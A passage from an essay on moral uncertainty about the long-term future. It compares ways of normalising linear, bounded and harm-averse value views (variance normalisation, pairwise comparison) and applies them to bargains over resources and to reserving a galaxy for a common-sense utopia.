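Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to variance normalisation. Keeping the same exchange rates for every decision avoids the problem, because a plan that maximises one fixed weighted sum can't score lower than another plan on every view. That is a good reason to normalise once, over all the decisions a person might face, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend. They base the rates on the probabilities someone would assign before seeing any evidence, so news about the size of the universe doesn't change the rates, but hardly anyone knows what those probabilities are.

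**Pairwise comparison** means finding something on which two views plausibly agree. The linear and harm-averse views both count bads without limit, so Moorhouse and MacAskill treat them as agreeing about how bad the worst future is. They support this by imagining the harm-averse view's ceiling on goods falling towards zero. In the limit, only suffering counts, and a view like that seems to agree with ordinary utilitarianism about how bad suffering is. The harm-averse and bounded views have the same ceiling, so the method treats them as agreeing about goods.

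With the numbers in the first table, these two links multiply the linear scores by 10,000, so a common-sense utopia scores 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the others. This result is attractive because the views then give the utopia similar scores and differ on how much more a larger future could add.

The drawback is that even a small credence in the linear view can outweigh the other views in almost every choice. One example is the choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. The gamble gains 999 on the linear view and loses 0.7 on each of the others, so a credence of 0.07 per cent in the linear view is enough to favour it. The harm-averse view counts for more when dystopia is possible. In the choice between safety and upside, the linear view prevails only if its credence is above about 8 per cent, assuming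 the other two views share the rest equally.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention an argument that would reverse this. Suppose advocates of each view had to divide up influence before learning what kind of world they lived in. Advocates of unbounded value would give up influence in worlds like ours to concentrate it in worlds where people could create far more value, perhaps an infinite amount.

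### Which answer decides what to do about other owners

If other owners' uses are good on balance, the linear view's answer matters most under every method in the table. Suppose holders of the correct values own 1 per cent of resources, and a deal would raise the others' value-efficiency from 0.01 to 0.05. On the linear view, the total rises by 0.04. On the other two views, the total is already so close to its ceiling that it rises by less than 0.001. The deal increases value on all three views, but only on the linear view is it worth giving up much for.

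The method of combining the answers matters when the others' uses might be harmful. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that these uses are worthless and a 10 per cent chance that they score −0.2. Negotiators have time for only one of the two bargains described earlier before they find out which is true. They can either exchange their 1 per cent share for 10 per cent or trade 0.1 per cent of the others' resources for a guarantee against harm.

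On the linear view, the exchange has an expected value of 0.082 and the payment 0.009. On the bounded view, the exchange scores about 0.8 and the payment about 1. On the harm-averse view, the exchange scores about −79 and the payment about 1. The table shows how much better or worse the exchange is than the payment. The standard deviation is calculated using the prior on which safety and upside tie.

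| Quantity set equal | Linear | Bounded | Harm-averse | Better deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | +0.07 | −0.2 | −80 | Payment |
| Gap from worst to best | +0.04 | −0.1 | −0.01 | Payment |
| Standard deviation | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.4 | Payment |
| Pairwise comparison | +730 | −0.2 | −80 | Exchange |

The harm-averse answer dominates in the top row, the bounded answer in the next row, and the linear answer in the last row. With equal standard deviations, no single view dominates.

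Some evaluators may prefer to keep a linear scale and give bads extra weight as a compromise. MacAskill estimates in draft work that, under moral uncertainty, bads should get about four to ten times the weight of goods. In this example, the payment becomes the better deal at a weight of about five, which is within that range, so his estimate doesn't settle the choice. He also expects bads to be less common than missed opportunities for good, and tentatively suspects that work on the upside is generally the higher priority.

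If there is time for both deals, most of the disagreement disappears. Adding the guarantee to the exchange lowers the linear view's score by only 0.001 if the others' uses prove worthless, and it avoids the outcome that dominates the harm-averse score.

### Why a small share for easily satisfied views looks cheap

A similar hedge is available for views that very few resources would satisfy. Suppose an evaluator has 90 per cent credence in a linear view that favours filling every galaxy with strange, blissful minds, and 10 per cent in a bounded view on which only recognisably human societies count. Reserving the Milky Way for a common-sense utopia gives up at most one galaxy in 20 billion.

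If the gap from extinction to the best future is equal on both views, the expected loss is at most 0.9 × 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, more than a billion times the loss. The ratio is the same if the gap from the worst future to the best is set equal instead, and no plausible difference in standard deviations would make the loss exceed the gain.

Pairwise comparison is the exception. If one common-sense utopia counts about equally on both views, the gain is about one utopia's worth of value, while the loss on the linear view could be the value of the best use of 5 × 10¹¹ stars. Strictly speaking, the method then favours keeping the galaxy. But the loss is only one part in 20 billion of the value achievable on the linear view, far smaller than the error in any estimate of *v*. Reserving only a single star system would reduce the loss further.

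A share of this kind doesn't help someone whose main concern is preventing harm, because setting aside a peaceful region doesn't prevent harm in the other 20 billion galaxies.

### Views that don't fit on any scale

All these methods require a numerical value for each outcome under each view. That excludes the views mentioned earlier on which some futures are incomparable or nothing makes up for torture, as well as any view that ranks futures without measuring how much better one is than another. An evaluator with some credence in such views has to decide separately how far they should constrain choices based on the average.

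Moorhouse and MacAskill describe comparisons between theories as very thorny. They tentatively conclude that the linear view should usually carry more weight when every option is better than extinction, because the methods they find most plausible, variance normalisation and pairwise comparison, both assign it higher stakes. They also tentatively conclude that plausible methods can disagree about which option is best. Some methods are sensitive to extremes in both directions, while others are sensitive mainly to the worst outcomes.
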